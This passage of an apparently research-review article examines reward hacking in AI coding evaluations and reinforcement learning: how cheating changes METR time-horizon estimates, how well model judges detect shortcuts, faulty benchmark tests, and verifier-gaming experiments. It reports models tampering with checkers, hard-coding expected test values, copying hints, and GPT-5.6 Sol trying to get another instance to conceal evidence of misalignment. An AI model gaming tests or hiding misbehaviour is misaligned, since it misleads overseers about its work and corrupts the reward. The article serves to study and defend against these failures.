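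A hypothetical model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and half of its 24 runs on twelve-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is 12 hours. If six of the failed twelve-hour runs were marked down for cheating and someone counts them as successes, the model has passed 18 of 24, or 75%. Its odds of passing now fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at twelve hours, a factor of three. If the odds keep falling at this rate with each twelvefold increase in length, they become even at 144 hours. Regrading six runs has raised the horizon from 12 hours to 144.

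The real fit uses many more tasks, but few of them are long. When METR evaluated Sol, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none was over 30. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of any task the model attempted. With so few failures on long tasks, the data don't determine where the curve should fall.

The same sensitivity appears without any cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's Joel Becker said adding or removing one task could change Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's later analysis estimated 12 hours, or about 7 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model's high scores seemed legitimate. The estimate even fell, from 12 hours to 9, when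 METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, because the fitted curve could then be steeper.

The evidence on GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, is much weaker. METR added the model to its public results in April 2026. An AI-generated news item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures and 13 hours with them counted as successes. Its figures should be treated with caution, because it wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work autonomously. If they are right, the scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of at least 24. Reclassified runs count for far more when a model is near the top of the task range, so this difference wouldn't mean that Sol cheated ten times as often.

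Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model completes tasks within the rules. It probably understates what the model could do, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, as seems true of most of the fixes that Opus 4.8 copied. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed would be better than any of these options, but slow for tasks this long. Until someone does that, publishing all three estimates, as METR did, at least shows readers how much the results depend on how cheating is counted.

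### How well model judges detect shortcuts

All of these estimates depend on reviewers finding the cheating. Language models do much of the first pass, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well they do it. The paper's benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. In one hack, an agent that was supposed to make some code faster changes a time limit instead.

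Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, including simulated tool use and user comments. Its instructions were to make the hacks subtle and the honest cases hard to recognize as honest. Three software engineers reviewed them, and the team kept the roughly 81% that the engineers accepted. The engineers' agreement on whether a trajectory contained a hack was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half the trajectories contained hacks, the engineers agreed on roughly 89% of all trajectories.

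The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare trajectories in groups. The paper describes the 63% as the share of all hacks detected, but it defines detection rate as a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and averages the result over the hacked and honest classes. On the full set, a judge that never flagged anything would have a standard macro F1 of about 33%, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50%. A judge that scored 45% without any false alarms would have caught about one hack in eight.

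Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that pattern. When it read trajectories one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its detection rate rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten. The judges were much better at naming mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, than at naming those that depend on context, such as leaked information or misused tools.

Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning and found that some judges had excused a hack because the simulated user accepted the work, and others because the agent had disclosed what it was doing. In other misses, the judge identified the bad code but classified it as poor engineering rather than reward hacking.

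That third group may reflect TRACE as much as the judges. Its categories include tangled code, excessive comments and wordiness, which METR's maintainers would have filed under code quality. The hack label fits if an agent padded its code to impress a grader, but a judge that calls such code merely bad is not obviously wrong. TRACE is also designed to be harder than most audits, and its judges date from January 2026 or earlier. On EvilGenie's short contest programs, GPT-5 caught every shortcut the researchers knew of. A model judge's reliability therefore depends heavily on what it reads and on how broadly the researchers define a hack.

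### Checking the judge

Agreement between judges is the easiest check to run, but it can be misleading. The three best models on TRACE gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, about as often as one model agreed with itself across repeated runs (90.1%), yet all three missed many of the hacks. Repeated runs agreed perfectly on tool abuse, a category the models were bad at identifying. Models on a panel can all miss the same hacks, so it is more useful to measure their agreement with people who have read the same evidence, separately for each type of shortcut.

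Human spot checks provide that number, but they have to cover the runs the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Checking only the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't find any of the shortcuts the judge missed. The formula for the maintainers also works here, with q as the share of runs flagged, s as the share of shortcuts the judge catches and f as the share of honest runs it flags. If a judge flags 10% of runs, catches 60% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 3% of honest runs, about 12% of runs actually contain shortcuts. The sample of unflagged runs also needs to be fairly large. If reviewers read 100 of them and find no shortcuts, up to about 3% of all unflagged runs could still contain one.

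False alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. On TRACE, the models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest trajectories. Reviewers of OWE-Bench confirmed just 38 exploit attempts among 2,912, and a panel with TRACE's false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 100 of the others, so without people checking each finding, most of the reported exploits would have been honest work.

Knowing the original verdict can also sway a judge. Cursor hid it from its auditor, but METR's maintainers knew that the patches had passed. That may have made them more lenient about whether the code worked, in which case the true gap is larger than METR reported.

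Readers of an audit also need to know what the judge saw. Even a judge with a full record of the agent's actions may miss a plan that appears only in its reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. METR credits OpenAI for not training against that reasoning, since doing so could lead a model to hide its intentions. METR also warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included Sol trying to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

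## When the stricter grader rejects correct work

Tests can also fail a patch that does everything the task asked. If the second verifier in a re-grade wrongly fails a patch that the original verifier passed, the gap between the two scores grows even though the patch is correct. If the original verifier wrongly failed a patch, the agent's original score was too low, and a second verifier that passes the patch shrinks the gap or makes it negative.

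### Why correct patches fail

Some tests accept only one implementation. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to show type hints in the tool's class diagrams. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a working fix without it fails on import, before any test has run. Aggarwal and Hu describe a milder case in Django, where a date field crashed on very large numbers. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly `0-0-0`. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

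Other tests check something the task never asked for. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even when they fixed what the description asked for. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test instances from hidden requirements. If a specification asks the agent to support JSON and CSV files, a hidden test may use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but it must not require YAML.

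Unstated names seem to cause many failures. Ding (2026) found that tests for 25 of 98 milestones, the units of work in that study, needed names the task didn't state. Agents failed those milestones in 80.6% of runs and the others in 48.4%, though part of the difference may arise because work that introduces new functions or classes is probably harder anyway. Agents also miss names that the task does give them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a program in stages, 44.1% of the missing names appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one. A check of 60 stages in that study traced every first failure to something the agent could have learned from a specification or the starting code. Someone therefore has to compare a failed hidden test with the task before treating the failure as evidence that the test is unfair.

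Correct work can also fail because of faults in the test environment. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes many such faults in the original SWE-bench Pro. On 253 Go tasks, the verifier ran the whole repository's tests instead of the relevant ones, which caused timeouts and exhausted the memory. On some Python tasks, the test runner started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed with the message "no tests ran". In other runs, an agent had temporarily set its changes aside and then restored them. This left outdated compiled files behind, so the verifier graded the old code.

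Random failures add up in a large suite. If each of 50 tests randomly fails one run in a thousand, the suite rejects about 5% of correct patches, and a second verifier with more tests rejects more. Re-running only the patches that passed makes this worse, because chance can then turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse. Even re-running the original tests on those patches would show a positive gap between the first and second pass rates.

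### How many benchmark tasks have faulty tests

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults severe enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details, as in the Pylint case, and in 18.8% they checked functionality the description left out, as with `nthroot_mod`. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

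The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, and unfair tests are probably more common among such tasks. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the figure for the whole benchmark may be higher than 16%.

In a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first read the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two reviews. In one, Codex-based agents investigated each task inside its repository several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). In the other, five engineers judged each task from the description, tests and gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis, and they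 found 249 (34.1%). The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

"Broken" here covers both faults that lower scores, such as strict tests and missing requirements, and faults that raise them, such as low-coverage tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The human reviewers gave low-coverage tests as the most common fault on 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Because the faults affect scores in both directions, adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct a published score.

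Agents can still pass some broken tasks. Frontier models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Thin tests explain some of those passes, and memory probably explains others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not require, and the model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A second verifier with tests like those would favor agents that remember or copy the published fix, which is worse than adding noise.

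### Rajan's audit: weak tests and faulty replacements

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests and then tried to repair them. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect patches that would pass a task's existing tests, and each project's own test program graded them. At least one such patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.6%). Nine of those tasks had a passing patch in the first round, and the other five had one in later rounds, when the model could learn from the failure logs. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the model made one attempt per task and succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks with a usable result.

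Running a patch proves that it passes, but the claim that it is wrong depends on language models' judgment. The sample is also only 49 tasks, all from Astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's 12 projects. With sampling error alone, the true rate for such tasks could be anywhere from about 18% to 42%.

Rajan then compared the scores of 134 published submissions on the 14 weak tasks with their scores on the 35 others. Within the same band of human-rated difficulty, the submissions scored 14.14 points higher on the weak tasks, and 123 of the 134 did better there. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the difference was 25.64 points. The paper gives a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points, which looks far too narrow because it treats the submissions as separate studies, although all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happen to be easy, they are easy for nearly every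 submission, and adding more submissions doesn't correct for that. If the average pass rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between randomly chosen groups of 14 and 35 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a difference of 14 could be chance.

Even if the difference is real, overly strict tests could explain it. Weak tests reject less correct work, and some of the 35 "robust" tasks may have tests that are too strict. That would lower scores on those tasks and produce the same difference without a single wrong patch passing. Rajan instead reads the difference as a sign that models more often submit wrong patches that pass on the weak tasks. Rajan also counts OpenAI's 59.4% as support, although OpenAI was mostly counting tests that fail correct work. Both audits support the view that many tasks mismeasure agents, but accepting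 wrong patches and rejecting correct ones move scores in opposite directions.

The repair stage is more useful for re-grading. Rajan had a model write new tests for 11 tasks, each meant to block a known wrong patch, and had a model judge decide whether each test would do so. The judge declared 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. Rajan then ran eight of the tests the judge had endorsed. One worked as intended, six failed on the gold patch, and the test runner could not load the eighth. One of the six asserted that Django's `escape` function turns HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. Another passed the same argument twice, which is an error in Python whatever the patch does. The judge was correct about what the tests would check if they ran, but failed to detect that they could not run or that they asserted something false.

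### Running each new test on the reference first

Rajan's remedy was a gate that every new test has to pass before the judge sees it:

1. The program inserts the new test into the project's own test file, next to the existing tests.
2. It applies the gold patch and runs only the new test, using the project's usual test program.
3. If the test fails, the program discards it and asks the model for a replacement.
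4. If the test passes, a model judge reads it three times and decides by majority whether it would catch the wrong patch.

The gate reached a clear result on 105 tests and rejected 65 (61.9%). The exact figure is a little uncertain because the paper also reports 65 of 105 for the earlier run without the gate, which produced only 87 tests. In a re-grade without the gate, each of those 65 tests could have failed correct patches from every agent. Nine of the 11 tasks ended with tests that passed both the gate and the judge. Rajan estimates that only three would have if no replacements had been allowed. Simply asking the model for more tests worked as well as asking it to check different properties.

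Newer models presumably write fewer tests that crash, but they still write tests that require too much. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Opus 5, turned written specifications into automatic checks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, even though each agent could see a correct implementation. The false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required.

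The gate also relies on the judge to decide whether a test would fail on the wrong patch. A useful test must do this as well as pass on the right patch, but the loop as described runs the test only on the right one. Running it on the wrong patch too would show whether it fails there, without a judge.

### Tests that only the reference satisfies

A test that requires something specific to the gold patch always passes the gate. The Pylint test that imports `get_annotation` and the test that requires `0-0-0` would both pass. SWE-ABS had this problem in 53 of its 500 tasks.

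A verifier's self-tests can have the same fault as the verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a verifier that the model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote for a tool whose users may leave out a default value. Every successful example the model tried included the value, and the verifier passed all of its self-tests. On hidden cases, it rejected four of nine correct uses, and all four left the value out.

The direct remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the reference solution, or gold patch, write another correct one. Dan and colleagues did this when they revised SWE-bench Pro. After one engineer corrected a task's instructions, another who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team accepted the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task from Vuls, a security scanner, agents had followed the instructions and reported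 the name `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The revised instructions require removing the `.app` ending. One blind solution can't represent every valid approach, but unlike the gold patch, it can show whether the tests accept a correct solution written from the instructions alone.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags from two audits by models and people, and found that the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks were wrong. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They classified 141 as having requirements the instructions never stated and 247 as having defects in the verifier or environment. For many of the 247, they only narrowed which tests run, so 247 is not the number of tasks that had been failing correct work.

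Patches from many agents can serve as a rougher substitute for blind solutions. *TestJack* (2026) considers new tests for behavior that a task's description implies but doesn't state. For each test, it calculates the share of models that fail it in most of their previously passing attempts. If nearly all the models miss the same requirement, the description is probably at fault, and the failures don't count against the agents. This rule can excuse real omissions, because agents may recognize an implied requirement but skip it if they have learned that untested work earns no reward.

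Work on unsolved tasks suggests that when every agent fails a task, the task should be inspected but isn't necessarily faulty. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) traced several such failures to problems in its own specifications and to overly strict comparisons, and agents recovered once its developers fixed them. Some of the other unanimous failures came from blind spots that the agents shared. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that every agent had failed and kept 78 as candidates for real difficulty. The others needed repair, removal or more evidence.

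### Re-grading the failures

In the opposite experiment to SWE-ABS, Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests that seemed too strict and re-graded failed patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Two model judges had flagged 117 tasks as having tests that enforced unstated details. On 108 of these, at least one agent's patch had failed the tests for the issue without breaking anything else, which gave 2,186 patches to re-grade.

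Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the strict parts of the tests without seeing any agent's patch. A loosened suite counted only if it still failed the unrepaired code, passed the gold patch and passed the patches that had succeeded before. The model produced valid versions for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 120 of the 417 failed patches (29%) now passed, 96 of them from just five tasks. The researchers read some of the patches from each of the five, and in four tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Those new passes were mostly wrong patches that the looser tests accepted. Some of the 1,331 are probably wrong too, since one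 loosened test accepts any absolute path that mentions Pylint, even an incorrect one.

Counting every new pass as correct would raise each submission's score by 6.6 to 12 points, with a median of 9. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, which is right at least for the tasks they re-graded. It is still large compared with the average drop of 14.56 points under SWE-ABS. If both re-grades were entirely correct, the net overstatement would be closer to 6 points than 15. The two lists of agents may not match, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how much re-grading only the passes can miss.

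### Correcting a gap for false rejections

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and stricter tests reject 80 of those 400 patches. The score falls from 80% to 64%, a gap of 16 points. The formula for METR's maintainers also works for rejections. If x is the share of passes that the stricter tests reject, r the share of correct patches they reject, and d the share of wrong patches they reject, the share of passes that are really wrong is

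(x − r)/(d − r)

With x = 20%, r = 10% and d = 100%, this is 11.1%, or about 44 patches instead of 80. The corrected gap is 8.9 points. A verifier that is right about nine correct patches in ten has therefore produced almost half of the apparent gap, because correct patches far outnumber wrong ones among the passes. The correction grows quickly with r:

| Correct patches the stricter tests reject | Corrected gap in points |
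|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 |
| 5% | 12.6 |
| 10% | 8.9 |
| 15% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 0 |

If the stricter tests also miss some wrong patches, the corrected gap is larger. With r at 10% and d at 80%, it is 11.4 points.

The patches that failed the original tests need the same attention. If 30 of those 100 patches were correct, the agent solved about 386 tasks (356 of its passes plus those 30), and its original score of 80% was less than 3 points too high. If 50 were correct, the true score would be about 81%, so the original score was slightly too low.

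The share of correct solutions that the stricter grader rejects, r, is hard to measure. Gold patches can't be used to measure it when the gate has already removed every test they fail, because r would then be zero by construction. METR could use them to measure r for its maintainers because the maintainers had not been chosen for accepting those patches. For tests, r has to be measured on many correct solutions written independently of the gold patch. If the stricter tests reject 5 of 50 such solutions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and the corrected gap anywhere from 13 points to zero.

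### Checks to report with a re-grade

A new test suite needs at least two controls: the gold patch, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. Dan and colleagues report that both controls always behave this way on their final 642 tasks. A re-grader can run them without human review and repeat them several times to expose random failures. The re-grader should also rerun the original tests in the same environment. Aggarwal and Hu did this and counted a patch as newly passing only if its published failure recurred.

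The next item is an estimate of r, with the number of independent correct solutions it is based on. If estimating r would take too much work, people can instead read a random sample of the reversals, as long as they can answer that a rejected patch was correct or that the task doesn't specify enough to decide.

Anyone publishing a re-grade should also report all four cells of the two-by-two table, or state that they re-graded only the passes. They should show how the reversals are spread across tasks, too. One bad test can reject the patches of thirty agents at once, so a few hundred reversals may come from a dozen tests, few enough for someone to read. For the same reason, Aggarwal and Hu calculated their margins of error by resampling tasks instead of patches.

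## Re-grading during reinforcement learning

On a benchmark, an incorrect patch that passes the tests only adds one to the score. In reinforcement learning, the patch also earns a reward, which trains the model to make the same mistake more often for as long as the tests accept it.

The strength of this push depends on what else happened on the task. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each rollout with its group. In the version that Moya and colleagues use, the learning signal for a rollout is essentially

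advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, two fix the bug, one passes by a shortcut and five fail. All three passes get an advantage of about 1.3, so training reinforces the shortcut as much as a real fix. On a harder task, where the shortcut is the only pass among the eight, its advantage is about 2.6. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve without one.

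### Scoring each rollout twice

To see whether this is happening, researchers train on one verifier and score the same rollouts with a second. They log the second score but never use it to update the model. If they did, the model would start to fit the second verifier too, and that verifier would no longer be an independent check.

If the original and re-graded rewards rise together over time, the model is probably getting better at the task. If the original reward rises while the re-graded reward stays flat, the extra reward is coming from work that the second verifier rejects. If the re-graded reward falls while the original reward rises, the model is getting worse at the task, which is reward hacking in the training sense.

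The level of the re-graded curve is a better guide than the distance between the curves. Suppose the second verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct work, and a model that never cheats improves from solving 30% of tasks to solving 70%. The gap grows from 3 points to 7 even though the first verifier never accepted wrong work. A small gap can also mislead, as it did for the SpecBench compilers that didn't work at all. In one run by Khalifa and colleagues, a stern instruction not to tamper with the tests brought the hacking rate below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero.

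The second verifier can be slow or expensive because it doesn't have to score every rollout. With 400 independent rollouts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), a gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 3 points. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so a real run would need somewhat more rollouts to get the same margin.

### The condition for rising reward and falling correctness

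Moya and colleagues work out when the two curves separate. They assume that the verifier never rejects correct work, so every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error. They call all accepted errors "hacks", including honest mistakes. With p as the pass rate and q as the share of passes that are wrong, the rate of correct work is

p_G = p(1 − q)

Training can raise p_G by raising the pass rate, and lower it by raising the wrong share. Correctness falls while reward rises when the second effect is larger, that is, when

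p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

For example, suppose a model passes 60% of tasks, but 20% of those passes are wrong. It then does 48% of tasks correctly. If training lifts its pass rate to 65% but more than about 26% of the passes are now wrong, the model does fewer tasks correctly than before, even though its reward has gone up by 5 points.

The next question is what makes the wrong share grow. The answer is easiest to state for the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses, p_H/p_G. In the idealized training that they analyze, the logarithm of this ratio grows at the rate

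p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, respectively, more likely. The first term, "leakage", can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that turn rejected work into correct work favor accepted errors even more. For example, a coding agent that learns to read test files closely might become better both at fixing bugs and at hard-coding the expected answers. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so a larger share pushes the model harder toward producing more of them.

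In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, and training can adjust each separately. The formula then reduces to (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the accepted error becomes more likely relative to the correct response only if it is already the more likely of the two.

In a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all its responses, errors that start as a minority of the accepted responses can come to dominate. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small network that began with two-thirds of its responses accepted. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose throughout the run. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose at first but later declined, so re-grading only the early checkpoints would have missed the decline.

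### Why the training log can't expose accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that, without a second verifier, no method can guarantee finding wrongly accepted responses from the training log, for example by looking for an odd jump in reward. They compare two runs with the same model, tasks, verifier and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in the first run, but some are wrong in the second.

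1. Both runs start from the same model with an empty log.
2. Because everything so far is identical, both draw the same task and the model produces the same response.
3. The verifier gives both responses the same reward, because its verdict depends on the response and not on whether the response is truly correct.
4. Both runs make the same update and the same log entry, so they are still identical when the next step begins.

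The two logs therefore match to the end. An alarm computed from the log goes off in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. If the random choices can differ, the logs still have the same probability distribution, so the alarm's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Similarly, no automatic correction that uses only the log can be guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct work, because a correction that removes errors in one possible world removes correct answers in another that fits the same log.

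The proof doesn't apply to anyone who knows what the code was supposed to do, because that knowledge comes from outside the log. The log includes every response, so a programmer who knows this can often see that a function just returns the expected value. The proof rules out relying on the original verifier's rewards, however many there are. A second test suite that misses the same errors as the first wouldn't help, because it would give the same scores in both runs.

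### Correcting the updates with a sample of audits

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues check some of the accepted responses for correctness during training. They use these audits to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely. They then remove the part of that change that would alter the overall pass rate, and subtract the rest from the normal update. The pass rate keeps growing at the same speed for the moment, so any reduction in accepted errors has to be matched by an increase in correct responses.

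They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, using a non-programming task. The model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, which gives a 12-digit answer, and the verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits but an error in the first ten, so the model can earn full reward by copying it.

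Ordinary training raised the share of accepted responses on test prompts from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions moved in the same direction. When the researchers audited every accepted response and applied the correction, correctness reached 97.2%. When they audited only about a quarter of the accepted responses, an average of 72 per run, it reached 95.2%. Subtracting the estimated change without also preserving the pass rate worked as well by the end (98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with partial auditing), so preserving the pass rate mainly made the improvement come sooner.

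The run shows how quickly training can amplify a shortcut that the model already knows. It provides little evidence about how often a model would discover one, because the researchers first trained the model on examples of copied hints. Accepted errors made up 56% of its passes before reinforcement learning began, which also made the audits unusually informative. If only 1% of a coding agent's passes were wrong, 72 random audits would find no errors about half the time.

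Two of the assumptions, that audit labels are exact and that tests never reject correct work, are also hard to meet in coding. The audit labels in this experiment were exact, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. Coding tests do reject some correct work, and cutting accepted errors without lowering the pass rate then no longer guarantees that total correctness rises. The theoretical guarantee also requires exact updates and audits that cover all the errors, although the experiment worked without either.

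### Countdown-Code's visible and hidden rewards

In Countdown-Code, which is closer to real coding, a model can edit both an arithmetic puzzle and the code that checks it. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on a reward for correct formatting and a visible reward, which depends on whether the checker passes, even if the model has edited it. They used the hidden reward, which depends on whether the submitted expression solves the original puzzle, only to measure the results.

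The researchers trained eight open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to tamper and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then tried a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the visible check. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by tampering, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

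Fine-tuning on those few examples changed what several of the models learned during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hacking rate of up to 96%, although it hadn't learned to tamper without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, so the effect depends on the model. Once tampering took hold, the hidden reward leveled off in the two models that had hacked without fine-tuning, which had stopped improving at the puzzles. It fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as they abandoned puzzle-solving skills they already had.

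A single re-grade before training prevented most of this hacking. When the researchers scored the o4-mini solutions with the hidden check and removed the tampered ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. Filtering with the original verifier had let the tampered solutions through because the tampering made them pass it.

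On ordinary programming problems, failing a hidden test may just mean a bug, so a second model, GPT-5 nano, reads each solution together with the visible tests (up to three per problem) and the hidden ones. It confirms a hack only if the code copies specific values from the visible tests or returns a fixed value that satisfies them. In one confirmed case, the function was supposed to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The answer in both visible tests was 1, so the function always returned 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues classify another solution as a bug; it passed its visible tests with a general sorting method but did not set the first element to 1.

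By this rule, hacks made up 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions on the programming benchmark HumanEval before this training and 41% afterwards, even though the training used only arithmetic puzzles. The monitor's agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, so the exact rates are much less certain than the increase.

### Training on the stricter verifier instead

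If a second verifier catches a shortcut, developers can also use it as the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without such a verifier as the reward. The tasks are logic puzzles in which the model sees which of several trains go east and has to state a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car."

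A weak verifier checks whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without stating any rule. The stricter verifier applies the same answer to a copy of the puzzle in which all the trains and cars have new names. A real rule still works because renaming doesn't change properties such as a car's color, but a list of names fails. This second check needs no new attempt by the model and no human judgment.

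Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each. The only difference was which verifier supplied the reward. In the run with the weak verifier, the scores from the weak and strict verifiers rose together until about step 250. The weak score then kept climbing while the strict one leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

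Because the runs were otherwise identical, they are good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, but they are only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. The strict score leveled off instead of falling, so the model stopped getting better at finding rules but didn't clearly get worse. The near-zero gap in the second run shows only that this particular shortcut was absent. Both verifiers would accept any trick that survives a change of names, so neither the reward nor the gap would reveal it.

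The same test on finished models suggests that longer training may lead to more shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B used no such shortcuts on 1,000 tasks. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning, used 13. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort, mostly on the hardest puzzles.

For code, the closest equivalent to renaming the trains is running the program on new inputs with the same structure as the visible ones. That would catch a table of stored answers, like the one in SpecBench's C compiler task.

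### Verifiers that score too high or too low

Verifiers differ in both the number and the direction of their mistakes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this on a non-coding task where they could compute the true score exactly. The model reads an access policy, a set of rules for whether to allow or block an action, and explains one decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

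The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers, while the exact verifier also scored every rollout. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowers that verifier's score, and the model learned to cite more, typically seven or eight where three might be enough. The flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

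The drop of 0.064 understates the harm done by the flawed verifier. Two runs that used the exact score as the reward improved to an average of 0.871, so the flawed verifier left the model about 0.20 below what the same amount of training could have achieved. When a re-graded curve falls slightly or even stays level, there may be a similar loss that only a comparison run would show.

The table shows the true score after training with six of the verifiers. All runs started at 0.731, and two figures mean two runs.

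| Verifier used as the reward | Its scores on average | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but for a policy with one rule missing | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | Too high | 0.714 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the features are sufficient | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |

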